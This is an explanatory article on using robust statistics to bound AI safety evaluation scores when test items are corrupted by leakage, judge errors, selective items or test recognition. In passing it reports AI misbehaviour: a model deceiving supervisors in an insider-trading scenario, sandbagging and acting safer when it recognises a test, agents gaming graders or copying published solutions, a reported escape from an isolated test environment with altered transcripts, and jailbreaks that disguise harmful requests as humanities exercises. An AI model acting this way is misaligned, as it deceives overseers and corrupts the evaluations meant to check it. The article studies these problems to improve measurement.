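# Robust statistics for AI safety evaluations with corrupted test items

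## Safety scores and the basics of robust statistics

Robust statistics deals with data that is partly wrong. Ordinary methods assume that every observation comes from the population under study, while robust methods allow for some share that doesn't. The theory covers how much error those observations can cause in an estimate and which estimators keep that error smallest.

In a safety evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI model a set of test prompts or tasks, records how often it behaves unsafely, and publishes the result as a percentage. Some of the recorded results may be false: the test may have been in the model's training data, someone may have chosen the prompts to mislead, or the grader may have made a mistake.

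### How a safety score is made

The evaluator starts with a set of items, each consisting of a test prompt or task and its scoring rule. The model responds to each item, and a judge, which can be a person, another model or a simple text-matching program, decides whether the response counts as unsafe. The evaluator then averages the verdicts to get the failure rate, which is 2% if the judge marks 20 of 1,000 responses as unsafe. When the items are attack prompts (often "jailbreaks", which try to trick a model into complying), the failure rate is usually called the attack success rate.

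*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) expresses these steps in symbols. A system L gives the response R = L(P) to a prompt P, and the judge J returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. The score is the average of J over all the test prompts. The paper also defines s, an ideal criterion that always gives the correct verdict, such as an expert ruling on whether a response breaks the developer's policy. Evaluators generally have no access to s. They want to know α, the probability that s returns 1 on a prompt drawn from the whole population of prompts that the test set represents. The score estimates α, which is the true rate, meaning the failure rate the model would have if no item were corrupted.

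How well the score tracks α depends on two properties of the judge. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe responses that it catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. The expected score is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally unsafe systems, each with α = 0.5, and a judge that correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. The expected scores are 0.46 and 0.60 because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. These figures imply that it catches 76% of the first system's unsafe responses and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

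False alarms matter most when failures are rare, as they are in many published safety scores. If the true failure rate is 2%, and a judge catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags only 1% of safe ones, the formula gives an expected score of 2.78%. About a third of the recorded failures are then false alarms.

Real judges can differ by far more than this. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that gives a model the same harmful requests several times, unchanged. The attack success rate is 100% with a judge that only looks for refusal expressions, 50% with the model Qwen3 as judge, and 42% in an informal manual review.

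The averaging step also involves choices that the final score doesn't show. Chouldechova and colleagues examine an earlier comparison that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two jailbreaking methods. The first method needed only one success among 392 sampled responses per prompt, while the second had a single response per prompt. A prompt that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the two percentages measure different things.

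### The main kinds of score

The **failure rate on harmful requests** is the most familiar safety score, though developers often publish its complement. In the system card (the testing document released with a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports a "harmless response rate" of 94.67%, with a margin of 0.73 points, for the model on its own, which means a failure rate of 5.33%. The failure rate was 0.47% in the company's consumer app, where a system prompt gives the model standing instructions. Anthropic says it deliberately grades this test conservatively. In one case, the model declined to name an injection dose but then described how to make an injection safer. Many responses of this type discouraged drug use, but the judge still flagged them for procedural detail. A more lenient judge would have produced a lower failure rate from the same responses.

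A model that refuses everything has a failure rate of zero but is useless, so evaluators also measure the **refusal rate on harmless requests**. If a model declines 3 of 500 harmless questions about medicines, the rate is 0.6%. Anthropic's figures were 0% for Fable 5.1 on its own and 0.34% in the app, so the system prompt that was associated with far fewer failures was also associated with slightly more needless refusals. OpenAI also pairs the two measures in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra and reports that the model improved on both. When the requests are harmful, a higher refusal rate is safer. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, for example, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

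Some judges give a **severity grade** instead of a yes or no. On a scale from 1 (harmless) to 10, five responses might get 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, for an average of 2.4. Developers can also turn grades into a rate by choosing a cut-off. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives an example, although the grades measure something other than severity. A judge model scored transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2 from 1 to 10 for signs that the model knew it was in a test and acted on that knowledge. Anthropic reported that 43% scored 6 or higher. With such a rule, a grading mistake changes the rate only if it moves a score across the cut-off, for example from 5 to 6 but not from 6 to 10.

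To measure **dangerous capabilities**, the evaluator counts the tasks a model completes. A model that builds a working exploit for 12 of 40 known software flaws has a success rate of 30%, and a higher rate is worse. Often a program does the scoring. In one of Anthropic's cyber tests, which measures how well a model's safeguards work, an attacking model tries to achieve a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files, and an automated check determines whether it succeeded.

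Refusals complicate capability scores because a model that declines a task may well have been able to do it. For this reason, Anthropic took several of its scores on biological tasks from an earlier version of the model without harmlessness safeguards. It also has some outside evaluators test versions without harmlessness training. Testers who have only the public release must decide how to count a refusal. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Claude Fable 5. One set credited answers from a fallback model that responds when Fable 5 refuses, and the other counted every refusal as a failure.

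Finally, a reader can turn any of these numbers into a **rank**. If three models fail on 1%, 2% and 6% of harmful requests, they rank first, second and third, but the ranks don't show that the first two are close. Ranks can also be unstable. In Anthropic's table of harmless response rates, Fable 5.1 comes last of five models without a system prompt. In the app it comes second of four, behind Fable 5 by 0.01 percentage points, which is less than the margin of error on either score (0.08 and 0.07). In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a change of evaluation procedure moves one family of attacks from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

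### Sampling error and corruption

The margins in Anthropic's tables raise the matter of sampling error, which comes from testing finitely many items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible items. For scores of 0 and 1 with average s̄ over n independent items, the standard error is

√( s̄ (1 − s̄) / n ).

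At a failure rate of 2% on 1,000 items, the standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or about 0.44 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about 1.1% to 2.9%.

The standard error formula assumes that test items are independent. Many tests contain groups of related items, and for these the formula gives too small a standard error. Miller's example is MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems that each appear in several languages. Accounting for the groups raises the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. A safety test that puts one harmful request in seven languages could have the same problem.

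The formula also breaks down when no failures are observed. With zero failures in 1,000 items, it gives a standard error of zero, yet a model with a true failure rate of 0.3% would still show no failures about one time in twenty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Adding items to a test reduces sampling error but not the error caused by corrupted items. A corrupted item is one whose recorded outcome does not show how the model would behave on a fresh item of the same kind, and the corrupted fraction, ε, is the share of such items in the test. Suppose ε is 1% and every corrupted item hides a failure. For example, the model may refuse a prompt because that exact prompt was in its training data, but comply with a new prompt like it. If the recorded failure rate is 2%, the true rate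 is 3%. The table applies Miller's formula to this invented case at three test sizes.

| Items | Recorded failures | Hidden failures | Standard error (points) | 95% interval | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 0.44 | 1.13% to 2.87% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 0.14 | 1.73% to 2.27% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.04 | 1.91% to 2.09% | 3% |

The error from corruption stays at one percentage point at every test size. It exceeds the standard error once the test has more than about 200 items, and at 100,000 items it is more than twenty times as large. As the test grows, the interval narrows around the wrong number, so the largest test looks the most trustworthy even though its interval misses the true rate by the widest margin.

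Repeating the questions does not help either, because asking again does not change whether the model saw a prompt in training. Miller recommends sampling several answers to each item, but this averages out only the randomness in the model's responses. In an example where item difficulty is evenly spread, two answers per item cut the variance by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

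Developers sometimes find corrupted items in scores they have already published. Anthropic corrected the BrowseComp score in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. BrowseComp is a capability test of finding obscure facts on the web. An improved check found three more items that the model had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic marked them as wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. This small correction was possible only because Anthropic knew which three items were affected. The problem is harder when an evaluator suspects that some fraction of the items is corrupted but cannot tell which ones.

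### The origins of robust statistics

According to the review *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024), George Box seems to have introduced the word "robustness" in 1953 for procedures that are insensitive to departures from ideal assumptions. In 1960, John Tukey drew attention to how badly small departures affect some standard methods.

Peter Huber introduced the basic model of robust statistics in 1964. In this model, each observation comes from the right distribution with probability 1 − ε and from an unknown, arbitrary distribution with probability ε. Huber assumed that the right distribution was normal and that ε was known. The second assumption is hard to meet in safety tests, where the corrupted fraction is usually unknown.

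Frank Hampel developed tools for comparing estimators in his 1968 doctoral thesis and a 1971 paper, including the influence function and the breakdown point. The influence function describes how much a small amount of contamination at a given value shifts an estimate. The breakdown point is roughly the smallest corrupted fraction of the data that can make an estimate arbitrarily bad. Hampel defined it in the limit of very large samples. In 1983, David Donoho and Huber gave a version for finite samples, based on how many of a dataset's n entries must be corrupted to do this. Their version is the natural one for a benchmark with a fixed list of items.

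Robust statistics in Huber's sense covers errors that enter during data collection. Blanchet and colleagues contrast these with shifts that come afterwards, when the conditions in which people use a result differ from those that produced the data. A safety test with no corrupted items can still mislead if the public sends the model requests unlike those in the test, and Huber's theory does not correct for that.

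The five severity grades from before (1, 2, 2, 3 and 4) have a mean of 2.4 and a median, or middle value, of 2. If the judge misreads the last response and gives it a 10, the mean rises to 3.6 but the median stays at 2. If a typing error makes that entry 100, the mean rises to 21.6 and the median is still 2. Errors can move the median to any value only if they corrupt at least three of the five entries.

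The median has a serious drawback in safety work. If the 10 is correct, and one response in five really was dangerous, the median still ignores it. On pass-or-fail items the median is nearly useless, because it is 0 whether 20 or 400 of 1,000 items are failures. Evaluators also cannot spot false pass-or-fail entries by their size, as they can with a grade of 100, because a false 0 looks exactly like a true one.

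A false entry on a pass-or-fail test can do only limited damage. On a test with 1,000 items, it changes the failure rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Whether that matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. Leaving sampling error aside, a recorded failure rate of 2% on 1,000 items supports the claim that the true rate is below 5% unless at least 30 failures were recorded as passes, but five such errors are enough to invalidate the claim that it is below 2.5%. Refusal rates, severity grades, capability scores and ranks need the same analysis to determine which of them remain meaningful, and at what fraction of corrupted items.

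## How test items become corrupted and which way the score moves

In the worked example above, every corrupted item hid a failure, so the published failure rate was too low. Corruption can also add failures that would not appear on a fresh test. The direction of the error depends on how the items became corrupted and what the test measures.

A model looks safer when it mishandles fewer harmful requests or completes fewer dangerous tasks. If it has memorised the solutions to a set of hacking tasks, it looks more dangerous than it is. Most research on contaminated tests comes from capability testing, where people worry about scores that are too high. For dangerous capabilities, a score that is too high overstates the risk, which is at least the more cautious error.

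### How answers reach a model

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination into five types according to which precaution fails to stop it. The types differ in what reaches the model and when.

| Type | What reaches the model | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item itself, word for word or in paraphrase | Keeping the test private, or removing copies from the training data |
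| Derivative | The document from which someone wrote the item | Control over sources, or items that combine several sources |
| Temporal | The later event that settled the answer | Items about matters still open when the model's training data ends |
| Distributional | The general pattern of the items | New or altered items that still measure the same thing |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | An isolated test environment and a review of transcripts |

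Keeping a test private prevents only direct contamination. A private hacking test based on documented software flaws is still open to derivative contamination, because the model may have read the public reports on those flaws. Acquired contamination depends on the run. The same test can be clean for a model without internet access and corrupted for one that has it, so benchmark writers cannot rule out this type for every user.

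The taxonomy fits capability tests better than refusal tests. A request for help with a crime has no secret answer to leak, since the model should decline whether or not it has seen the prompt before. The prompt itself can still leak, perhaps with examples of good or bad responses, and this could make the model more or less likely to refuse. Angulo and colleagues also exclude cases where a model tricks the grader or behaves differently because it recognises a test. Both matter for safety scores, but neither gives the model information about an answer.

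Published documents seldom give readers enough information to rule out any of the five types. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine system cards, benchmark papers and third-party reports. Of 38 documents, 5% fully reported how the evaluators had handled direct contamination, 21% at least mentioned it, and none covered all five types. These percentages are rough, because the coders often disagreed about whether a category applied.

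### Leakage into training data

People usually worry that a model has learned to refuse a leaked safety prompt and little else, which would make its measured failure rate too low. An experiment by the Aithos Foundation, which studies how reliably AI systems make decisions, suggests that a leak can also make the rate too high.

The experiment used an insider-trading scenario that Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn published in 2024. They had found that GPT-4, under pressure, would trade on inside information and deceive its supervisors. The Aithos researchers generated 200 variants of the prompt with the same meaning: 50 much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. They ran each variant and the original 100 times on every model and counted how often the model helped with the trade instead of refusing.

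Claude Sonnet 4 never broke the rule on any version of the prompt. Llama 3.3 broke it in over 85% of runs on the published text but in only about 1% on the much shorter variants. Qwen 3 broke it in 0% of runs on the much shorter variants and about 30% on the slightly shorter ones. Chance cannot explain Llama's gap, since the standard error for 100 runs at 85% is less than four percentage points. An evaluator would have judged Llama 3.3 very unsafe using only the published prompt, but would have found almost nothing wrong using only the short variants.

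The Aithos researchers suspect that the published prompt leaked into the training data of newer models and became a trigger for the misbehaviour it was meant to detect. They did not show this directly, and they describe the cause as an open question. The original dataset did carry a canary string, a marker that lets developers filter a file out of their training data.

Some results fit this explanation. Llama 2, an older model, also failed more often as prompts approached the published length, but it failed about as often on the published prompt as on others of similar length. Other results fit less well, because the newer models' failures also rose on reworded prompts of about the original length. These could count as close copies, but length itself may also matter, and a much shorter prompt may leave out some of the pressure that leads a model to trade. Settling the matter would require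 training two otherwise identical models, one with the prompt in its training data and one without.

On capability tests, leaked answers can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, uses MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, to help assess whether people could lose control of the model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.7, and Muse Spark 15.8. When Meta inspected the transcripts, the two leading models seemed to recall winning solutions to some of the test's competitions. If memory accounts for much of their lead, their scores overstate their ability to do original engineering.

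### Familiar wording and added difficulty

If models do well on safety tests partly because the prompts are familiar, unfamiliar wording should raise the failure rate. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite harmful requests from AILuminate, a safety test by the industry consortium MLCommons, as humanities exercises. One style turns the request into a theological debate in archaic language, and another turns it into a stream-of-consciousness memoir. Across 31 models, the attack success rate rose from 3.84% on the original prompts to 55.14% on the rewritten ones. The paper's headline figure, for the benchmark overall, is 55.75%.

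The rewriting also makes the prompts harder to handle safely, so the gap of about 51 points does not show how much leakage improves the original score. Each new prompt hides the harmful aim in unusual language and sets a demanding task, such as resolving the theological debate and writing out the result as a modern protocol. Galisai and colleagues designed these tasks to compete with the model's tendency to refuse. A model that had never seen an AILuminate prompt could refuse every plain request and still fail on the rewritten ones. Style alone made a difference of nearly 28 points, with success rates of 36.83% for the memoirs and 64.68% for the theology.

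To isolate the effect of familiarity, an evaluator would need new, unpublished requests in plain language that are as difficult as the AILuminate prompts. If the models complied with 4% of these, familiarity would explain almost none of the gap and the disguise nearly all of it. If they complied with 30%, familiarity would account for about 26 points and the disguise for the other 25. The published figures are compatible with both cases. An evaluator also could not subtract the same correction from every score, because the gap between original and rewritten prompts was 14 points for Anthropic's models and 72.5 for Moonshot AI's.

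A disguised request is also a different kind of item from a plain one. The 3.84% could be an accurate failure rate for plain requests but a poor guide to how models treat disguised ones. In that case, the conditions of use would have changed, but none of the original items would be corrupted. For a more careful check for distributional contamination, Angulo and colleagues suggest that the evaluator choose in advance changes that leave the task intact, such as new names or numbers, and report the scores with and without them. Turning a request into a theological debate goes well beyond such changes.

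### Answers found during the test

AI agents can run programs and often browse the web, so they may find an answer instead of working it out. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the logs of its own agent evaluations for such cases and published the results in November 2025. On Cybench, a test with 40 hacking tasks, it found that GPT-5 had succeeded with the help of a published solution in three cases, and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, in one. On 498 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it found that o3 had used an existing fix twice.

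CAISI concluded that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its tests, although attempts were much more common. For example, every model it checked tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench task, but no guess was right. A failed attempt like this does not corrupt the item, because the model gets no credit for it.

Successful shortcuts raise the score, which makes the model look more dangerous on a hacking test. A few cases can matter when the test is small. If GPT-5 had attempted each of the 40 tasks once, three false successes would have added 7.5 points to its score. CAISI ran some models several times per task, so the actual effect may have been smaller. On SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per task, two cases in 498 come to 0.4 points.

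CAISI had people confirm the successful cases but warns that its search may have missed others. A capable model could also interfere with the evidence. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models taking a test of hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment and into outside systems. OpenAI first said that the models had reached an answer key, but independent investigators concluded that the models were attacking the scoring system, and also found altered transcripts. Breaking out of the test is itself evidence of hacking ability, so it would be a mistake to deduct these successes and call the model less dangerous.

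### Items chosen or altered to mislead

Someone who chooses the test items can move a score in either direction without changing any outcome, because the chosen items need not represent the whole pool. Suppose a model fails on 100 of 2,000 candidate prompts, a rate of 5%. A person who knows the results can pick 1,000 prompts on which the failure rate is 0%, or a different 1,000 on which it is 10%.

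Such selection isn't necessarily dishonest. Some projects collect items that a current leading model gets wrong and later use them to test newer models. This is a sensible way to build a hard test, but the older model will score lower on it than on ordinary items, so comparing it with newer models will exaggerate their progress.

An attacker can also alter items to lower one particular model's score. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, did this with three small open models and 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Slight changes of wording lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 59% to 46%, a net loss of about 37 correct answers. Qwen2-7B stayed at 74%, and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 69% to 71%.

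Helping a chosen model was harder than hurting it. In another experiment, Dubrovsky and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 81% to 86%, but the same questions lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 16 points. In the Mistral experiment they had full access to the models, which an outsider would not have with most commercial systems. The results show that selective alteration is possible, but not how well it would work on larger models.

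MMLU measures knowledge, so a lower score on it is little evidence about safety. The same kind of alteration on a test of dangerous capabilities would make the chosen model look safer than its rivals. On a refusal test, wording that disrupted the model's refusals would make it look less safe. A company could gain from altered items that target its own model on a capabilities test or a competitor's model on a refusal test.

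### Wrong labels and judgments

A judge can make a model look safer or less safe, depending on how often the model really fails. By the formula in the previous section, the expected score is above the true rate α when false alarms outnumber missed failures, that is, when FPR × (1 − α) is greater than (1 − TPR) × α. Solving for α gives

α < FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR).

For the judge in the earlier example, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, the dividing line is 0.01 / 0.11, or about 9.1%. A true rate of 2% is below that line, so its score was too high. If the true rate is 20%, the expected score is 18.8% and the model looks safer than it is. The judge's errors move both scores towards the dividing line, so the two models seem more alike than they are.

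The inequality also explains the scores of the two equally unsafe systems in the example from Chouldechova and colleagues. Both have a true rate of 50%. The dividing line is 40% for the first system, so its score is too low, and 75% for the second, so its score is too high.

Evaluators often use several judges to reduce such mistakes. Galisai and colleagues, for example, took the majority verdict of three models. This helps if the judges make different mistakes, but if all three take a dangerous recipe in archaic language for harmless fiction, the majority verdict is wrong too. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn that judging models with other models can add uncertainty unless someone checks the verdicts against human judgments or actual task results.

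When a program does the grading, a model may satisfy the program without doing the task. CAISI found that o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, had passed five of the 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks this way, about 1% of the test. On a set of 15 hacking tasks, several models got credit without exploiting the software flaw that the task was about. Like answers found during the test, these errors make a model look more capable than it is. Isolating the model from the internet would not prevent them, so the evaluator has to fix the grader.

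Refusals, by contrast, can make capability scores too low. OpenAI therefore counts them as successes, which gives an upper bound on what the model can do. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the company's tests, argues that this adjustment probably produced a few large jumps in GPT-6 Astra's scores. Counting refusals as successes can thus make scores too high, but overestimating a dangerous capability is usually safer than underestimating it.

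An error in the answer key can also lower or raise a model's score. A model that works out the right answer loses credit, and one that has memorised the key's wrong answer from a leaked copy of the test gains it.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently because something in the prompt suggests a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how a model may deliberately underperform on capability tests, which researchers call sandbagging, or act more safely and cooperatively than in ordinary use. Either behavior makes the model look safer than it is.

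Signs of a test can also make a model behave worse. A model that treats a harmless request as a trap may refuse it, and one that treats a scenario as fictional may take a harmful action it would avoid if the people were real.

To look for signs that a model has recognised a test, researchers usually read the reasoning it writes before it answers. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, calls recognition stated in this reasoning "verbalized" evaluation awareness and notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all reported it. Apollo tested Muse Spark before its release and observed the highest rate of verbalized awareness it had seen in any model. Muse Spark sometimes named Apollo in its reasoning.

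Meta then used a classifier to search Muse Spark's reasoning for any suspicion that the model was in an alignment test. The average rate was 17.6% on public benchmarks and 1.0% on internal tests that Meta had not publicly discussed. These averages give every test equal weight, whether it has 100 samples or 9,131. Pooling all the samples instead nearly halves the public rate, to 9.9%, and raises the internal rate to 1.2%. Ulurmak and Kurban argue that claims about evaluation awareness should state their denominators.

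Meta suggests the difference may have arisen because Muse Spark encountered public discussion of the benchmarks during training, or because the internal scenarios seemed more realistic. If the first explanation is right, leakage is one cause of test recognition, and an evaluator who adds separate estimates of the two will count some items twice.

The share of samples in which a model recognizes a test can differ from the share with corrupted outcomes. A model that suspects a test and refuses a harmful request may have refused it anyway, so the recorded outcome would still be right. Meta looked for an effect of suspicion by comparing samples in which Muse Spark expressed it with samples from the same test in which it did not. The table gives four of these comparisons. The last column is the share of suspicious samples multiplied by the difference in outcomes, which is how far suspicion would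 have moved the overall score if it had caused the whole difference.

| Test and measure | Samples with suspicion | Result with suspicion | Result without | Implied effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptionBench: deception score | 35.75% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| AbstentionBench: correctly declining to answer | 8.49% | 0.82 | 0.57 | 2.1 |
| CharXiv Missing Images: inventing an answer | 6.98% | 0.14 | 0.32 | 1.3 |
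| IHEval: following the right instructions | 6.80% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.3 |

Suspicion was most common on DeceptionBench, where it made almost no difference because the model rarely deceived anyone either way. On the other three tests, the model behaved better when it expressed suspicion. These differences are statistically significant, but the largest implied effect is only about two points.

These estimates could overstate the effect of suspicion, because the comparison does not show that suspicion caused the better behaviour. For example, a question about an obviously missing image may be both easy to recognise as a test and easy to answer correctly. The estimates could also be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing this down, and Meta's method would place such samples in the group without suspicion. If silent recognition also improved the model's behaviour, the measured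 difference between the groups would shrink. Meta describes its analysis as preliminary for reasons of this kind.

An experiment that changes a model's awareness of being tested gives better evidence. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work at Apollo Research, reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it. This supports the view that a model can look safer when it recognises a test. The size of the effect may vary between models and tests, so evaluators cannot use it as a general correction.

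A change in test recognition from one model to the next is also hard to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model made about 30% more comments about being in a test than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them. There was less evidence of a large change in how it reasoned about tests.

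OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) raises a similar difficulty. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra but performed about the same on most alignment tests. The extra awareness may have had no effect. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic, and argues that because tests tend to become more misleading over time, similar scores mean that developers are losing ground. The scores alone are consistent with both views, since a model that had become less safe but better at recognising tests could produce the same results. In its earlier caution about an absence of observed failures, OpenAI also refers readers to its findings on awareness and the limits of its monitoring.

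### Errors that cancel out

Several kinds of corruption can affect the same test, and their errors may cancel out. Suppose a model has a recorded failure rate of 2% on 1,000 items, but leakage has hidden 10 failures and the judge has wrongly flagged 10 safe responses. The recorded rate equals the true rate, even though 20 items are corrupted.

Now suppose the evaluator improves the judge, which removes all 10 false alarms. The recorded failure rate falls to 1%, half the true rate, so the score is further from the truth than before even though the test has fewer corrupted items.

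## Contamination models and the bounds they give for a failure rate

Errors can cancel out or add up, so many true failure rates are consistent with the same recorded rate. An evaluator who cannot tell which items are corrupted can still calculate the highest and lowest of these true rates, given an upper limit on the corrupted fraction ε and a contamination model, which is an assumption about which items can be corrupted and how.

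The choice of contamination model can matter more than the size of ε, the maximum share of corrupted items. Suppose an AI model is recorded as failing on 10 of 1,000 harmful requests, a failure rate of 1%, and ε is 4%. The true failure rate is at most about 1.04% under one standard contamination model, but it could be 5% under another.

### Huber contamination

In symbols, Huber's model is

Q = (1 − ε)P + εG.

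P is the distribution of correct results, G is an arbitrary distribution of false ones, and Q is the mixture of the two that the evaluator sees. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) calls the source of the false results an "adversary", a figure of speech that covers accidents as well as sabotage. In Huber's model, the adversary can add false results but cannot see or remove the correct ones.

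On a pass-or-fail test, each distribution reduces to a single number. If p is the true rate and g is the failure rate recorded on corrupted items, then

q = (1 − ε)p + εg, and so p = (q − εg) / (1 − ε).

The evaluator doesn't know g, but it must lie between 0 and 1. The true rate is highest if the corrupted items show no failures (g = 0) and lowest if they show only failures (g = 1), which gives the bounds

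(q − ε) / (1 − ε) ≤ p ≤ q / (1 − ε).

A failure rate must lie between 0 and 1, so the interval is cut off at those values. With q at 1% and ε at 4%, the lower formula gives −3.1%, so the lower bound is 0. The upper formula gives 1.04%.

Counting items gives the same upper bound. At worst, all 10 failures are among the 960 sound items, a rate of 10/960, or 1.04%. The model assumes that corruption is independent of an item's correct outcome, so without corruption the other 40 items would have failed at the same rate, adding less than half a failure on average.

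### Replacement corruption

A stronger adversary sees all the results before choosing which ones to change. In the version that Diakonikolas and Kane use, the adversary can replace up to εn of the n results in a sample with any values.

This adversary can go straight for the failures. Suppose the AI model would really have failed on 50 of the 1,000 requests. The adversary turns 40 of those failures into passes, and the evaluator sees 10 failures, a rate of 1%. The opposite is also possible: the model never failed, and the adversary turned 10 passes into failures. In general, replacement can move the rate by up to ε in either direction, so the bounds are

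q − ε ≤ p ≤ q + ε,

again with a stop at 0 and 1. In the example, the true rate lies between 0 and 5%.

The upper bounds differ so much because failures are rare. Replacement can corrupt a chosen 4% of the items, all of them failures, whereas the random 4% corrupted under Huber contamination includes hardly any. The relative difference is smaller at higher failure rates. If q is 10%, the upper bound is 10.4% under Huber contamination and 14% under replacement.

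Both pairs of bounds come from econometrics. In *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, Horowitz and Manski (1992) give each observation a correct value, an erroneous value and a hidden switch that determines which of the two the researcher sees. The switch is independent of the correct values in "contaminated sampling", as in Huber's model, but may depend on them in "corrupted sampling". Horowitz and Manski point out that corrupted sampling matches the replacement process Donoho and Huber used to define the breakdown point.

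Horowitz and Manski derive the replacement bounds by splitting the true rate into two parts. The sound items contribute between q − ε and q, depending on how many of the recorded failures are false. The corrupted items would have contributed between 0 and ε without the corruption. The sum therefore ranges from q − ε to q + ε. Horowitz and Manski also prove that both intervals are tight, meaning that every rate inside them is compatible with the data, so narrowing them requires a further assumption.

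US household incomes for 1989 illustrate the bounds. According to official statistics, 51.5% of households had an income below $30,000, but up to 12.1% of households had not given full answers, and the Census Bureau had filled the gaps with estimates. If non-response was unrelated to income, the true share was between 44.8% and 58.6%. Without that assumption, it was between 39.4% and 63.6%.

Horowitz and Manski also quote a standard textbook on robust statistics that puts gross errors in routine data at 1% to 10%, so an ε of 4% is not extreme. As ε rises from 1% to 10%, the upper bound for a recorded failure rate of 1% rises from 2% to 11% under replacement, but from 1.01% to 1.11% under Huber contamination.

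### Which kinds of corruption fit which model

Huber contamination is the right model only if an item's chance of corruption does not depend on how the AI model would have behaved on the uncorrupted item. The same kind of corruption can meet this condition in some cases but not in others.

| Kind of corruption | Huber contamination fits if | Replacement is safer if |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage into training data | A random part of the test leaked | Prompts that defeat AI models leak more often |
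| Answers found during the test | The agent takes shortcuts equally on easy and hard tasks | The agent takes shortcuts mainly on tasks it cannot solve |
| Wrong verdicts | A technical fault overwrites verdicts at random | The judge makes more mistakes on unsafe responses |
| Test recognition | The sign of a test is unrelated to the request, such as a file format | The requests that look most like tests are also unusually easy or hard |

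Leakage can make the Huber upper bound far too low. Suppose the AI model would fail on 50 of 1,000 fresh requests, a true rate of 5%, but refuses any request that leaked into its training data. If 40 random items leaked, about two of them would have been failures. The recorded rate is then 4.8%, and the Huber upper bound is 4.8% / 0.96, or 5%, which matches the true rate. If the 40 leaked items are all among the 50 the model would have failed, the recorded rate is 1% and the upper bound is 1.04%, almost four points too low.

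We have good reason to expect leaks of the second kind, because people tend to share only the jailbreaks that work, and developers may train a new model on prompts that worked against the last one. Evaluators can't detect these leaks from the score alone, since a model with a true failure rate of 1% and no leaked items would also record about 10 failures.

Judge errors are a less obvious case where the Huber formula fails, because they depend on the correct verdict. The judge in the earlier example caught 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 1% of safe ones, which turned a true failure rate of 20% into a score of 18.8%. It was wrong on 2.8% of the items (2% missed failures and 0.8% false alarms). Putting 2.8% into the Huber formula gives an upper bound of 19.3%, which is below the true rate. The replacement model gives a valid upper bound of 21.6% with the same 2.8%.

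Huber's model can describe this judge, but only with a larger ε. The judge produces the same scores as one that gives the correct verdict 89% of the time and otherwise ignores the response, calling it unsafe with probability 9.1%. The Huber fraction is the remaining 11%, or 1 − TPR + FPR, and the upper bound is 21.1%. Many of the verdicts in that 11% happen to be right. An error rate found by checking the judge's verdicts counts only the wrong ones, so it belongs in the replacement formula.

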